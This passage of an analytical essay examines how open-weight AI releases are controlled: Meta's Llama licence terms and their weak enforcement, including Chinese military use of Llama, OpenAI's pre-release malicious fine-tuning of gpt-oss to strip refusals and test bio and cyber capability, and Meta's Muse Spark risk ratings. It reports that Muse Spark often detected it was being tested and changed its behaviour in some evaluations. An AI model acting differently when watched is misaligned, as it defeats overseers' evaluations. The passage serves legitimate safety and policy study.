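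Meta might have had difficulty proving that the weights were a trade secret even before the leak. The *LLaMA License Agreement* limits recipients to non-commercial research and bars military and surveillance uses, but it has no confidentiality clause. It allows recipients to "reproduce, distribute, and create derivative works" for research, although they may not sublicense those rights. It states that it and its documentation are the parties' entire understanding, so Meta could hardly point to an unwritten duty of secrecy. A court might still have inferred one from the application process, but a developer that wanted a strong trade-secret claim would have asked each researcher to sign a confidentiality agreement.

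### What the Llama licences allow

Meta soon stopped trying to keep its best model's weights from the public. On 18 July 2023, about four and a half months after the leak, it published Llama 2 for anyone to download. Meta's rights did not prevent this, because it could waive the rights it had used against GitHub's users. Zuckerberg presented the release as open source that would drive innovation.

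The licence is free and covers most commercial use, but it excludes some users and some uses. For this reason, the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open source, objects to calling it open source in *Meta’s LLaMa license is not Open Source*. The Initiative holds that users should be able to decide how to use the technology without asking anybody. The exceptions matter for containment because they are the part of its control that Meta tried to keep.

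The best-known exception affects only a handful of very large companies. Fortune (2023) reported that any organisation with more than 700 million monthly users in June 2023 had to ask Meta for a separate licence. Meta's *Llama 4 Community License Agreement* (2025) keeps the clause and lets Meta grant or refuse the request "in its sole discretion". The clause counts users only in the calendar month before the model's release, so a start-up with 10,000 users in that month does not need Meta's permission, even if it later grows to a billion.

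Llama 2's terms also forbade using the model to improve other language models. According to Meta's *Troubleshooting & FAQ*, developers have been allowed since Llama 3.1 to train other models on Llama's outputs, a form of distillation, as long as they give credit. If they distribute a model trained this way, its name must begin with "Llama".

Most of the use restrictions are in a separate document that the licence incorporates, Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* (2025). Users agree not to use the model, or let others use it, for a long list of purposes, including terrorism, malicious code, fraud, weapons, and "military, warfare, nuclear industries or applications, espionage". The list also includes more ordinary activities, such as sending spam, giving unlicensed legal advice and operating critical infrastructure. In its FAQ, Meta gives the example of an electric company that wants to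 use Llama to help manage Burlington's power grid, which the policy prohibits. Users also may not remove Llama's safety measures.

The policy for Llama 4 also excludes the European Union, as IO+'s *European Union excluded from Llama 4 multimodal models* (2025) reports. Meta does not license its multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, to individuals domiciled in the EU or companies with their principal place of business there. The exclusion began with Llama 3.2 in September 2024. Meta had announced it in advance, blaming "the unpredictable nature of the European regulatory environment", as Silicon UK's *Meta Refuses EU Release Of Multimodal Llama AI Model* reports. Hugging Face then blocked downloads from the EU, according to Durner, in *Multi-modal Llama EU availability*.

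This exclusion depends on who the user is and has little to do with what the model can do. An American company may build a product on Llama 4 and sell it in Europe, and engineers in its European offices may do the work. According to Meta, an employee who lives in the EU and works directly for a non-EU company may use the model for that job but not for personal projects. A European criminal who ignores licences can get the file from many sites outside Europe.

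### Conditions and promises

When somebody breaks a use restriction, the owner's remedies depend on whether the restriction is a condition or a promise (also called a covenant). A user who breaks a condition has no permission and may be infringing copyright, whereas breaking a promise is only a breach of contract because the permission stays in place.

The leading American case is *Jacobsen v. Katzer*. Robert Jacobsen ran a project that published free software for controlling model trains under a public licence called the Artistic License. Matthew Katzer, who sold competing software, copied some of the project's files without describing his changes or including the licence information, both of which the licence required. According to Stanford CIS (2008), part of Stanford's law school, a trial judge refused Jacobsen an injunction because the licence was "intentionally broad" and Katzer had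 at most broken a contract. The federal appeals court disagreed, noting that the licence granted its rights "provided that" users met its terms. Filewrapper, a legal blog, explains that these words signal a condition under California contract law.

The distinction matters because copyright has stronger remedies. Brooks Pierce's *Federal Circuit Says "Open Source" Licenses Are Enforceable Under Copyright Law* lists easier injunctions, possible attorneys' fees, and statutory damages, which are sums set by law that an owner can claim without proving a loss. Arne (2008) adds that courts at the time could presume irreparable harm, which an injunction normally requires, in copyright cases but not in contract cases. Courts have since largely dropped that presumption, and Jacobsen failed to get a preliminary injunction when his case returned to the trial judge. But an owner who gives software away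 can still sue for infringement if the licence makes its terms conditions.

Meta's drafting looks especially strange in light of *Jacobsen*. The licence for the first LLaMA granted rights "subject to your compliance" with its restrictions and ended automatically on any breach, which is the language of a condition. The Llama 4 licence grants its rights without those words. It requires users to follow the acceptable use policy, which lists things the user agrees not to do, and a breach allows Meta to terminate the licence but does not end it automatically. A court could still treat the policy as a condition, but it reads more like a promise. Meta used its clearest copyright language in the clauses that keep out competitors and Europeans. The 700-million-user clause states that a company above the limit is "not authorized" to exercise any rights until Meta agrees, and the EU exclusion withholds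 the rights altogether.

Even a clearly worded condition might not turn military use into copyright infringement. In *MDY v. Blizzard* (2010), the federal appeals court that covers California held that World of Warcraft players who used a forbidden program to play automatically had broken their agreement but had not infringed copyright, because the rule they broke had too little to do with copying or the owner's other exclusive rights. Fine-tuning or redistributing a model is more closely connected to those rights than asking it questions. A user who runs an unaltered Llama model to plan a fraud might therefore break the contract without infringing copyright.

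All of this assumes that copyright protects weights. If it does not, as Henderson and Lemley argue, a user who breaks a licence condition does not infringe copyright, and Meta can rely only on the contract. In the Llama 4 licence, Meta tries to bind people who never click "I Accept" by treating any use or distribution as agreement. The *Llama 2 Community License Agreement* requires anyone who passes the model on to include a copy of the terms, which gives later recipients some notice. Whether the contract binds them depends on whether they saw the terms and whether a court treats their conduct as acceptance.

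Contract remedies are also poorly suited to the problem. Damages for breach compensate the party who received the promise, and Meta may lose nothing when a stranger uses Llama to write malware. A company whose computers the malware damages has suffered a loss, but it has no contract with the stranger. Meta could ask for an injunction, but it would first have to discover the breach and identify the person responsible. Meta acknowledges in its FAQ that it cannot see a downloaded model's inputs or outputs unless users publish them or send them to Meta. The policy gives an email address for reporting violations, so enforcement depends largely on such reports.

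Meta can do more against a user who is easy to find. In May 2026 a software project called Heretic removed all its altered versions of Llama from its public pages after a contractor acting for Meta sent it a legal notice, according to Techyon's *Heretic has been served a legal notice by Meta, Inc*, a summary of a Reddit post. This evidence is thin, but a volunteer project with a public address would plausibly rather comply than pay for a lawsuit, whatever the merits of Meta's claim.

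### Llama in Chinese military research

The ban on military use faced a public test in November 2024. In *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use*, Pomfret and Pang (2024) reported for Reuters on a paper by six Chinese researchers. Some of them were from two institutes under the Academy of Military Science, the main research body of China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA). The researchers had adapted a Llama model with 13 billion weights into ChatBIT, a tool for gathering intelligence and answering military questions. They hoped to extend it to strategic planning, simulation training and command decisions.

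Cheung (2024), a researcher at the Jamestown Foundation, an American think tank, describes other projects in a longer analysis, *PRC Adapts Meta's Llama for Military and Security AI Applications*. Engineers at the aircraft maker AVIC combined Llama 2 with another learning system to choose ways of jamming enemy radar. In a simulation, the combination scored roughly 25 to 31 percent better on the engineers' own measure of success. Researchers at the arms maker NORINCO explored using Llama 2 to control simulated troops. Other researchers studied Llama for Chinese police work.

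This evidence shows that people connected to the PLA used Llama for purposes Meta had forbidden, but it is much weaker evidence that Llama made the PLA more dangerous. ChatBIT's developers trained it on only 100,000 military dialogue records, which Joelle Pineau, then a vice president of AI research at Meta, called "a drop in the ocean". They compared it mainly with Vicuna-13B, another modified Llama, using scores that measure how closely an answer's wording matches a reference text. Such scores are weak evidence of whether an officer could rely on the answer. Pomfret and Pang could not confirm what ChatBIT could do, and the paper did not specify whether anyone had put it into service. The radar result came from a simulation and was also some way from a working weapon.

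It is also uncertain which Llama the researchers used. Both reports identify the model as Llama 2, but Pomfret and Pang date its release to February 2023, when Meta announced the first LLaMA. Cheung cites the first LLaMA's research paper and a training set of one trillion tokens (fragments of text), which also fits that version. Both versions' terms banned military use. If the researchers used Llama 2, they could have downloaded it under Meta's licence. If they used the first LLaMA, they presumably got it through Meta's approval process or from the leak. The contract claim would be considerably weaker for a leaked copy, because someone who took one may never have accepted any terms from Meta.

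Molly Montgomery, Meta's director of public policy, told Reuters that any use by the PLA was "unauthorized and contrary to our acceptable use policy". She was right, but Meta could do very little about it. It could terminate the researchers' licence, which would oblige them to delete the model, but it could not check whether they did. It could sue in California, whose courts have exclusive jurisdiction under the later Llama 4 licence. But a Chinese court would be very unlikely to enforce a Californian judgment against the army's own academy, which might also claim foreign state immunity. Cheung calls the licence's restrictions "paper tigers", and Gizmodo wrote that Meta had no recourse. RSIS (2025), a school of international studies in Singapore, says that enforcement remains difficult once users can modify a model for other purposes.

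Meta's better defence was about marginal risk. A spokesperson told Gizmodo that the alleged role of a single, outdated American model was "irrelevant" when Chinese companies were publishing their own models at least as fast as American companies. This is fairly persuasive given ChatBIT's modest size and age, but it doesn't show that the licence works. Even if the military ban was unnecessary here because Llama made no difference to the PLA, it would fail in the same way for a future model that did.

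Closed weights would not have completely excluded Chinese military researchers either. According to the OECD's *China Uses US AI Models to Enhance Military Capabilities* (2026), Reuters found in July 2026 that some of them had trained local systems on the outputs of American models, including ones from OpenAI and Anthropic. But OpenAI and Anthropic could look for such use and block the accounts, which Meta could not do for a model running on a computer in Beijing.

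Meta could also relax the ban whenever it wanted. Days after the Reuters report, it was promoting Llama for American national security, and its president of global affairs, Nick Clegg, argued that such deployments would support the "prosperity and security of the United States", as Fortune (2024) reported. Meta made this choice itself, as the holder of the right, though there are reasonable arguments for treating the American and Chinese militaries differently. The written policy for Llama 4 still bans military use, but in its FAQ Meta invites government agencies and others whose plans the licence prohibits to apply for case-by-case exceptions.

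### Whom the clauses protect

The main terms of the Llama 4 licence sort roughly as follows.

| Term | How it works | Whose interest it mainly serves |
|---|---|---|
| 700-million-user clause | No rights without a separate licence from Meta | Meta, against large competitors |
| EU exclusion | No rights to multimodal models for EU individuals and companies | Meta, against regulatory risk |
| "Built with Llama" and naming rules | Anyone distributing the model or a product built on it must give credit | Meta's brand |
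| Lawsuit clause | The licence ends for anyone who sues claiming that Llama infringes their intellectual property | Meta, against lawsuits |
| Indemnity | Users cover Meta against claims arising from their use of the model | Meta, against liability |
| Acceptable use policy | Users agree not to use the model for listed purposes | The public, and Meta's reputation |

The commercial terms are not unusual. Meta's *Llama 3.2 Community License Agreement* (2024) contains the same ones, and most companies that give software away protect themselves somehow. These terms are much easier to enforce than the use policy. A company with 700 million users has a public address, a legal department and a lot of money to lose, so it will probably ask for permission even if it doubts that weights are copyrightable. The naming rules apply to products that people advertise, so anyone who looks can see a breach.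 Fraudsters and foreign armies, the users whom the public most needs the licence to stop, have none of these features.

The sanctions differ too. A user who sues Meta, claiming that Llama infringes the user's copyright, loses the licence on the day of filing, whereas a user who builds malware with Llama keeps it until Meta finds out and decides to terminate it.

The use policy still has some value to the public. Law-abiding companies tend to follow their licences, so a utility like the one in Meta's Burlington example would probably keep Llama away from its power grid, and a bank's lawyers would veto a project that the policy forbids. Cloud companies such as Amazon and Microsoft also host Llama for customers and can suspend accounts that break the rules, but a customer who loses an account can download the weights and run them elsewhere.

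The public also cannot make Meta keep or enforce the restrictions that do protect it. Meta may grant exceptions, rewrite the policy for its next model or decide not to sue. It dropped its ban on training other models when it released Llama 3.1, and it could drop the ban on military use from a future licence just as easily.

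## OpenAI's gpt-oss: the owner tests its own release

Meta tried to control how people used Llama after publishing the weights, whereas OpenAI concentrated on the stage before publication. On 5 August 2025 it published two language models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, under Apache 2.0, a permissive licence that has no list of forbidden uses like Llama's. Before releasing them, its researchers retrained the larger model to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and computer hacking, and tested it. OpenAI found the results acceptable and released the ordinary version. The test was serious, but OpenAI ran it voluntarily, set the pass mark and decided whether the model had passed.

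### A release that OpenAI could not take back

The two models were OpenAI's first open-weight language models since GPT-2 in 2019, according to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss* (2025). The larger one has 117 billion weights and runs on a single data-centre chip with 80 gigabytes of memory, while the smaller one needs only 16 gigabytes, which many laptops have. On reasoning tests, the larger model came close to o4-mini, which OpenAI was then offering through its own servers. OpenAI also attached a usage policy, which is as hard to enforce against an anonymous downloader as Meta's.

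OpenAI released gpt-oss partly because of competition. Goldman (2025) recalls in *OpenAI launches its first open model in years* that chief executive Sam Altman had admitted to being "on the wrong side of history" about openness after DeepSeek's open models succeeded. At the launch, Altman said he wanted the world to build on AI created in the United States. OpenAI also argued that free models would help organisations that cannot afford proprietary ones.

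Goldman reports that OpenAI kept its training data and most advanced methods secret. Dylan Patel, founder of the research firm SemiAnalysis, thought OpenAI had deliberately built the models from publicly known components so that the release would reveal nothing valuable. OpenAI thus waived its rights in the two models' weights but kept its trade secrets in the process that produced them, which is roughly what a company would do to protect its business.

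OpenAI had planned to release gpt-oss in June. Altman first postponed the release because of "something unexpected and quite amazing", according to Tech.co's *OpenAI Delays Open-Weight AI Model for ‘Something Amazing’* (2025). On 11 July, about a week before the new date, he postponed it again to run more safety tests. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Hits Pause on Its Meta Killer* (2025) quotes his explanation that "once weights are out, they can’t be pulled back". The Decoder's *OpenAI delays release of open-weight model indefinitely over safety concerns* (2025) quotes his colleague Aidan Clark as saying "This one can't be deprecated", meaning that OpenAI could not retire the model as it retires old ones on its servers.

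In April 2025, a few months before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. Outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to the previous version. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with the irreversible release of gpt-oss-120b, which users were downloading more than 3 million times a month from Hugging Face alone.

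### The "High" threshold

OpenAI judged the release under its Preparedness Framework, its policy on capabilities that could cause severe harm. The framework tracks biological and chemical capability, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. The threshold that mattered for gpt-oss was "High". *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) quotes the framework's definition of a High model as one that can "significantly increase existing risk vectors for severe harm". In biology, this means giving novices meaningful help, beyond what they could get elsewhere, in creating a known biological threat.

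OpenAI uses judgement to decide whether a model rates as High. It sets "indicative thresholds" on particular tests, but it also considers who might attack, how, and what safeguards are in place.

The ordinary gpt-oss-120b stayed below those thresholds in all three categories. That might have been enough for a closed model, but anyone can retrain an open-weight model. Wallace and colleagues criticise earlier open-weight developers for measuring mainly how often the released version refused harmful requests, even though a determined attacker would use a retrained version instead.

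### Making the model worse on purpose

The researchers called their approach malicious fine-tuning. They imagined an attacker who had technical skill, good training software, specialist data and a computing budget of millions of dollars, but could not build a comparable model from scratch. They simulated this attacker using OpenAI's own reinforcement-learning tools, which make a model more likely to give the answers its trainers want by rewarding it for them.

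OpenAI first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly zero, with little loss of general ability. It then trained two specialised versions, one on biology questions with the use of a web browser, and the other on 264 hacking puzzles of the kind that students and professionals solve in competitions. It made no version for self-improvement, because it considered gpt-oss far from the High capability level in that area and doubted that a little more training would change that. OpenAI described the training only in outline and did not release the altered weights.

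The researchers mainly compared gpt-oss with o3, a strong closed model that OpenAI had already judged to be below High in both fields. For biology, they used a version of o3 that did not refuse requests, to estimate what an attacker might get out of the closed model by tricking it. They also compared gpt-oss with three Chinese open-weight models: DeepSeek's R1-0528, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen 3 Thinking.

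### Results in biology

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) and the study by Wallace and colleagues give the following human scores for comparison.

| Test | What it asks | Human score | Fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-form biorisk questions | Written answers about the stages of creating a biological threat | About 20% (experts) | Above |
| Virology troubleshooting | What went wrong in a virology experiment | 40% (average) | Above |
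| Tacit knowledge | Practical know-how that specialists seldom write down | 63% (expert at the 80th percentile); 80% (experts' most common answers) | Above 63%, but not above 80% |
| ProtocolQA | How to correct errors in published laboratory procedures | 42% (median expert) | Below |
| TroubleshootingBench | How to correct errors in unpublished laboratory procedures | 36.4% (expert at the 80th percentile) | Below |

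On the long-form questions, the released version scored about zero because it refused to answer, while the fine-tuned version beat the experts. Anyone who had tested only the released version would have badly underestimated what the weights could do.

The model was much better at answering questions than at repairing a failed experiment, and o3 generally beat it at both. Wallace and colleagues report that it scored one point above o3 on tacit knowledge and below it on everything else, but the model card lists o3 as ahead on tacit knowledge too. This small discrepancy may come from slight differences between the versions of gpt-oss tested. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, ran four more benchmarks. On these, the fine-tuned model averaged about the same as o3 and 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek's R1 with a browser.

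These results are only partly reassuring, because the High threshold concerns novices. A model that troubleshoots worse than the median scientist might still be very useful to someone who has never worked in a laboratory. None of these benchmarks measures how much better a novice does with the model's help.

OpenAI had also tried to limit gpt-oss's knowledge of biology during the original training by filtering out hazardous material and roughly halving several biology datasets. The halving made no clear difference, since gpt-oss scored about as well on biology as o4-mini, which had trained on the full amount. This is weak evidence against filtering in general, because a model can still learn most of what is in a large dataset from half of it, and Casper and colleagues cite other research in which more thorough filtering worked.

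### Results in cybersecurity

Fine-tuning achieved little here. The fine-tuned model scored 3 percentage points below o3 on professional-level puzzles, where a puzzle counted as solved if any of 12 attempts succeeded. The researchers also set up five simulated computer networks in which a model had to plan and carry out a whole intrusion, and no model succeeded in any of them without help.

An attacker can keep trying, but Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per puzzle to reach 75 percent on the professional set. That many attempts would probably expose an intruder on a live network, but they would matter less to a well-funded group searching open-source code for flaws on its own machines.

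The reasons for the failure make it less reassuring. The ordinary gpt-oss never refused these hacking tests, so its safety training wasn't holding it back. It lost track of time, misused its tools and abandoned promising approaches. These are general weaknesses of AI agents, and developers were working hard to fix them for commercial reasons.

### Which comparison carried the decision

OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that the fine-tuned model had not reached High in either field. That conclusion rests largely on a comparison with o3, which OpenAI had judged to be below High and which the fine-tuned model did not outperform overall. In cybersecurity, o3 was the only comparison, because the researchers did not test the Chinese models there.

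The inference is sound if OpenAI was right about o3, but it leaves uncertain how far the fine-tuned gpt-oss was below the High threshold in biology. The model roughly matched o3 on SecureBio's tests, and o3 was a strong model that OpenAI still considered below that threshold. On 17 July 2025, less than three weeks before the gpt-oss release, OpenAI published its safety report on ChatGPT Agent, which it treated as High in biology.

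Wallace and colleagues also compared gpt-oss with the Chinese models to estimate how much biological risk its release would add. On most tests, at least one of the Chinese models scored at or near the level of gpt-oss, and the researchers concluded that the release might add "a small amount" of new biological capability to what was already public. They had not fine-tuned the Chinese models, so they probably underestimated those models' capabilities, in which case the true addition would be even smaller.

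In SecureBio's assessment, the fine-tuned gpt-oss generally did better than R1, then the strongest open model available. Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking came out afterwards, and OpenAI found in follow-up tests that they were competitive with gpt-oss. Releasing gpt-oss would therefore have advanced the open frontier slightly at the start of the review but not by the end, although the model had not become any less capable. A marginal test is supposed to work this way, but because small additions can accumulate, Wallace and colleagues recommend looking at absolute risk as well.

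The case for release therefore depended mainly on the comparison with o3. The comparison with Chinese models made the decision easier, but on its own it could have shown only that gpt-oss was no worse than what was already available.

### What the outside reviewers got

OpenAI asked three outside parties to review the method: SecureBio, the AI evaluation group METR, and Daniel Kang, a researcher who studies AI hacking. They received an early draft of the study and some unpublished details, and had an hour to question the study's researchers. OpenAI acted on 11 of their 22 recommendations, including 9 of the 12 that the reviewers had marked as highly urgent.

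Some of the changes were substantial. OpenAI strengthened the simulated attacker by adding training data on debugging laboratory procedures, the model's weak point. It also replaced an outdated virology test and created TroubleshootingBench from procedures that scientists had used themselves and that were not available online.

OpenAI declined three urgent requests and published its reasons. One was to give the model several attempts at every test and keep the best. OpenAI had tried this on some tests and expected little gain from trying it on the rest. Another request was to drop ProtocolQA from the criteria for High because it covers real laboratory problems imperfectly, but OpenAI thought dropping it would leave a bigger gap.

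In their remaining request, the reviewers asked how much an open model adds for someone who already has a closed one and can turn to the open model whenever the closed one refuses. This is very close to the question of marginal risk. OpenAI replied that its closed models rarely refuse the benchmark questions, most of which are harmless stand-ins for dangerous tasks, so the calculation would reveal little. The reply is reasonable, but if closed models answer nearly all of the questions, the benchmarks cannot measure the main thing an attacker gains from open weights, which is a model that does not refuse dangerous questions.

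The reviewers were advisers. They could improve the test, and they did, but they had no power to stop the release.

### What such tests still miss

Casper and colleagues knew of no other frontier open-weight model whose developer had reported tests of this kind before release. OpenAI deserves credit for that, and its tests were demanding by the standards of the time, but they cover only part of what can happen to a published model.

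Besides fine-tuning a model, people can merge it with other models, remove parts of it or manipulate its internal calculations while it runs. Casper and colleagues note that researchers have mostly studied fine-tuning and that no existing set of tests covers the full range of methods. The results of fine-tuning also depend on the data and settings, so a failed attempt to make a model dangerous may only mean that the testers chose the wrong ones. Wallace and colleagues list similar doubts about their own work. They used fairly small datasets, gave the model simple tools and did not try teaching it the biological material that OpenAI had filtered out.

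A model can also get knowledge from outside its weights. Casper and colleagues describe an experiment in which a model that had learned almost nothing about biological threats could still answer questions about them when given a relevant textbook or paper. OpenAI's biology version had a browser, so its test captured some of this, but it could not include documents or search tools that did not yet exist.

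The hardest problem for a test before release is that better training methods and better software for directing AI agents can make a model more capable afterward. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI measured what skilled people could do with gpt-oss, but the weights will be available for as long as anyone keeps a copy.

Such tests also lack an agreed standard. Casper and colleagues worry that developers could learn to pass them with superficial safeguards. A less careful company could fine-tune its model with little effort, report no alarming results, and call this a worst-case test.

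### If the result had been bad

If the fine-tuned model had turned out to be well above High, OpenAI's exclusive rights would not have prevented the release, because OpenAI held them. No American statute in August 2025 required a developer to run such a test or barred it from publishing a model that had failed one. General liability law might have made OpenAI pay for some of the resulting harm, but having to pay afterward is different from being prevented from uploading the model.

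Under its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI commits to safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm from highly capable models. Most of its safeguards for closed models no longer work once the weights are published, so if gpt-oss had tested as High, OpenAI should have withheld or weakened it.

But the framework is company policy, which OpenAI wrote and can rewrite, and the Safety Advisory Group that applies it is part of OpenAI. The company could have freed itself from the framework, as Hobbes's sovereign can free himself from his own laws. OpenAI would have had other reasons to withhold a model that failed, including its reputation and the likely reaction of its staff, and these may well have been enough. It did delay the release to finish testing while its Chinese competitors were publishing quickly. Since the model passed, outsiders cannot know what OpenAI would have done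 if it had failed.

### Microsoft's permission

Microsoft also had legal rights over OpenAI's releases. It had exclusive rights to OpenAI's intellectual property, and its Azure cloud was the only one that could offer OpenAI's models through an API. Microsoft had invested in OpenAI since 2019, and after a reorganisation in October 2025 it owned about 27 percent of the business, a stake worth roughly $135 billion.

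The two companies signed a new agreement that month. In its list of the terms, OpenAI (2025) wrote that it "is now able to release open weight models that meet requisite capability criteria". The announcement does not define the criteria. They most likely set a maximum level of capability, which would let OpenAI give away weaker models while the valuable ones stay exclusive, but they could also set a minimum standard of quality.

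The word "now" suggests that the earlier terms were stricter, yet gpt-oss had already been out for 12 weeks. Microsoft had plainly not objected, since it was bringing a version of the smaller model to Windows on the day of the release. Either the old agreement allowed the release or Microsoft consented to it.

A ceiling could help with containment by accident, because very capable models tend to be both more valuable and more dangerous. But it would match danger poorly, since a small model unusually good at virology might have little commercial value and fall well under the limit. Only Microsoft could enforce the clause, and it would have no obvious reason to do so for a model that did not threaten its sales.

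Microsoft now has less reason to insist on the criteria, because it has less exclusivity to protect. In April 2026 the companies amended the agreement again. According to OpenAI (2026), Microsoft keeps its licence until 2032 but no longer has exclusive rights, and OpenAI can offer all its products on any cloud. OpenAI's summary of the amendment does not mention open weights, so it is unclear whether the criteria still apply.

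### Later models and the o3 yardstick

OpenAI published two more open-weight models on 29 October 2025, the day after it announced the first of those agreements. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard technical report* (2025) describes them as versions of gpt-oss trained further to label material according to a content policy that the user supplies. A website could use them to moderate comments, for example. Like gpt-oss, they are under Apache 2.0.

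OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard* presents baseline safety evaluations of the gpt-oss-safeguard models and compares them with the original gpt-oss models. This is a sensible way to assess a modest change to a model that is already public. Anyone could have given gpt-oss similar training, and the malicious fine-tuning study had already tried to train the same weights much further in a more dangerous direction.

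A stronger model would be harder to clear for release. OpenAI could infer that gpt-oss was below High because it did no better than o3, but closed models have since become far more capable. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced its first model at "Critical" in cybersecurity, the level above High. With the right tools, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. An open-weight model good enough to attract users in late 2026 would probably beat o3 easily, so OpenAI would have to decide directly whether it had reached High.

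Wallace and colleagues warned that if progress continued at a similar pace, even small open models might reach High, and developers would need new methods, such as weights that resist harmful retraining. Those methods are not ready. Casper and colleagues report that when independent researchers attack the best defences of this kind, the defences fail after a few hundred steps of further training, which an attacker may be able to run in minutes for tens of dollars.

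## Meta's Muse Spark: withheld in April 2026, published in October

OpenAI did not have to decide whether to publish a model that had tested as High, because gpt-oss tested below that level. Meta came much closer to that decision in 2026. On 8 April it launched a language model called Muse Spark but withheld the weights. Its evaluators could not rule out that the model, without safeguards, would substantially help people make chemical or biological weapons. On 15 October, Meta published the weights of a newer version. Meta had the same exclusive rights on both dates, and they allowed it either to withhold the weights or to publish them.

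### From a closed launch to a public download

Muse Spark was Meta's first new model since it reorganised its AI laboratories, as *Life After Llama* recounts. Critics had alleged that Llama 4's training data contained answers to benchmark questions. In June 2025 Meta spent $14.3 billion on a 49 percent stake in Scale AI and made Alexandr Wang, a co-founder of Scale AI, its chief AI officer.

Meta put Muse Spark into its assistant, Meta AI, and offered selected partners a private preview through an API. Fortune (2026) called this even more proprietary than the paid models of Meta's rivals. Meta also wrote that it hoped to open-source future versions. The closed release worried developers, many of whom had built projects on Llama, but they could not make Meta publish the model. People worried about weapons would be equally unable to make Meta keep the later model secret.

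Meta widened access in stages over the summer. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark 1.1* dates that version to 9 July, and its *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* says outside developers could now use the model through an API and connect it to other software. On 10 August Meta published the weights of Muse Glimmer, a much smaller model. Fox Business' *Zuckerberg lays out vision to put superintelligent AI in everyone's hands* gives its size as 30 billion weights, and NVIDIA's *Muse Glimmer* (2026) lists its licence as Apache 2.0, the permissive licence OpenAI also chose for gpt-oss. Meta also announced that it would open Muse Spark 1.2, which Fortune (2026) described as Meta's most advanced model on the market.

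By the time Meta did so, version 1.2 was no longer its best model. Wheatley (2026), in *Meta says it has caught up with Anthropic and OpenAI*, reported that version 1.3 came out in early September. On 12 October, Meta's *Introducing Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full* (2026) presented two new models as the company's "most capable models to date". Pogorelec (2026), in *Meta outlines Muse Wonder safeguards for AI agents acting on your behalf*, says they help AI agents remember details and work through complex tasks. Kitson (2026), in *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*, reports that Meta wants to keep Muse Wonder proprietary and that Wang cited security and performance as reasons.

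Three days after launching Muse Wonder, Meta published version 1.2 under the name Muse Spark Open. It has 816 billion weights, about seven times as many as gpt-oss-120b, and uses 42 billion of them at a time. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) advertises that two Apple Mac Studio computers, with about a terabyte of memory between them, can run the whole model. This weakens NTIA's hope that takedown requests would work better for very large models. The computers are expensive, but their owner can run the model without any hosting company knowing.

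### The "high risk" rating

On the day it launched Muse Spark, Meta published a new version of its policy on catastrophic risks, the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*. Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) called the new version "significantly updated and more rigorous". The policy covers chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, and loss of control, in which people can no longer properly test or oversee an AI system.

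Meta's evaluators give a model one of three ratings in each area:

- **Moderate or lower:** the model could not substantially contribute to any of the threat scenarios that Meta has listed.
- **High:** deploying the model could substantially contribute to at least one scenario, such as a small group with little training succeeding at complex laboratory work.
- **Critical:** merely continuing to develop the model could contribute in this way, or deploying it would "uniquely enable" an attack and Meta could not mitigate the risk in the planned setting.

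The rating describes the model before safeguards. Meta may still deploy a high-risk model if it adds safeguards and confirms that the remaining risk is "moderate or lower".

Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, dated 28 April, rates the model as high risk for chemical and biological weapons. Muse Spark did substantially better than human experts on sophisticated tests of biological knowledge and laboratory troubleshooting. The evaluators also found direct evidence of abilities that could help someone acquire, produce or release a harmful agent. The rating was cautious, because the evaluators had not shown that the model would contribute substantially to an attack, only that they could not rule it out.

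An advocate of open weights could have used some of Meta's own results to argue for publishing Muse Spark in April. Meta ran three tests of what it called bottlenecks and compared Muse Spark with three open-weight models, which it did not name. The strongest open-weight model came close to Muse Spark or beat it.

| Bottleneck test | Muse Spark | Strongest open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical threats | 66.7 | 53.3 |
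| Biological threats | 50.0 | 56.3 |
| Operational execution | 92.0 | 92.0 |

On these figures, much of the worrying capability was already public, so publishing Muse Spark might have added little risk. But the comparison covers only three tests, and Muse Spark was clearly ahead on chemical threats.

Meta's framework also makes it harder for a developer to rely on this argument. It covers only "net new" catastrophes, meaning those that people could not cause with existing tools if they had no general-purpose AI. Several of its cyber scenarios likewise compare an attack with what would be feasible if advanced AI did not exist. The baseline therefore excludes other companies' models. This is stricter than NTIA's definition of marginal risk, and it addresses Bengio and colleagues' concern about small additions to risk that accumulate.

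Meta rated the model's cybersecurity risk "moderate or lower", largely because it was not very good at hacking. Muse Spark solved 65.4 percent of the puzzles in the Cybench benchmark at the first attempt, against 93.0 percent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, although Anthropic's figure leaves out three of the 40 puzzles. Muse Spark scored zero on a second test of ten longer scenarios. Meta also rated the risk of loss of control "moderate or lower".

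Apollo Research, an outside organisation that tests AI models for deception, found that Muse Spark detected that it was being tested more often than any other model Apollo had examined. A model that detects a test may behave better than it would in ordinary use, which makes some of the behavioural results harder to trust. Meta investigated and found evidence of changed behaviour in 3 of 20 evaluations, none of which concerned dangerous capabilities or influenced the decision to launch.

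### Safeguards in the weights and on Meta's servers

Meta concluded that, with its safeguards in place, the remaining chemical and biological risk was "moderate or lower", and it launched the model. As safeguards, Meta had filtered the training data and trained the model to refuse dangerous requests. It also had filters around the model, systems to detect and deter persistent misuse, and monitoring of what users asked for over long periods. Only the data filtering and the refusal training are built into the weights.

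| Safeguard | Where it operates | What happens when Meta publishes the weights |
|---|---|---|
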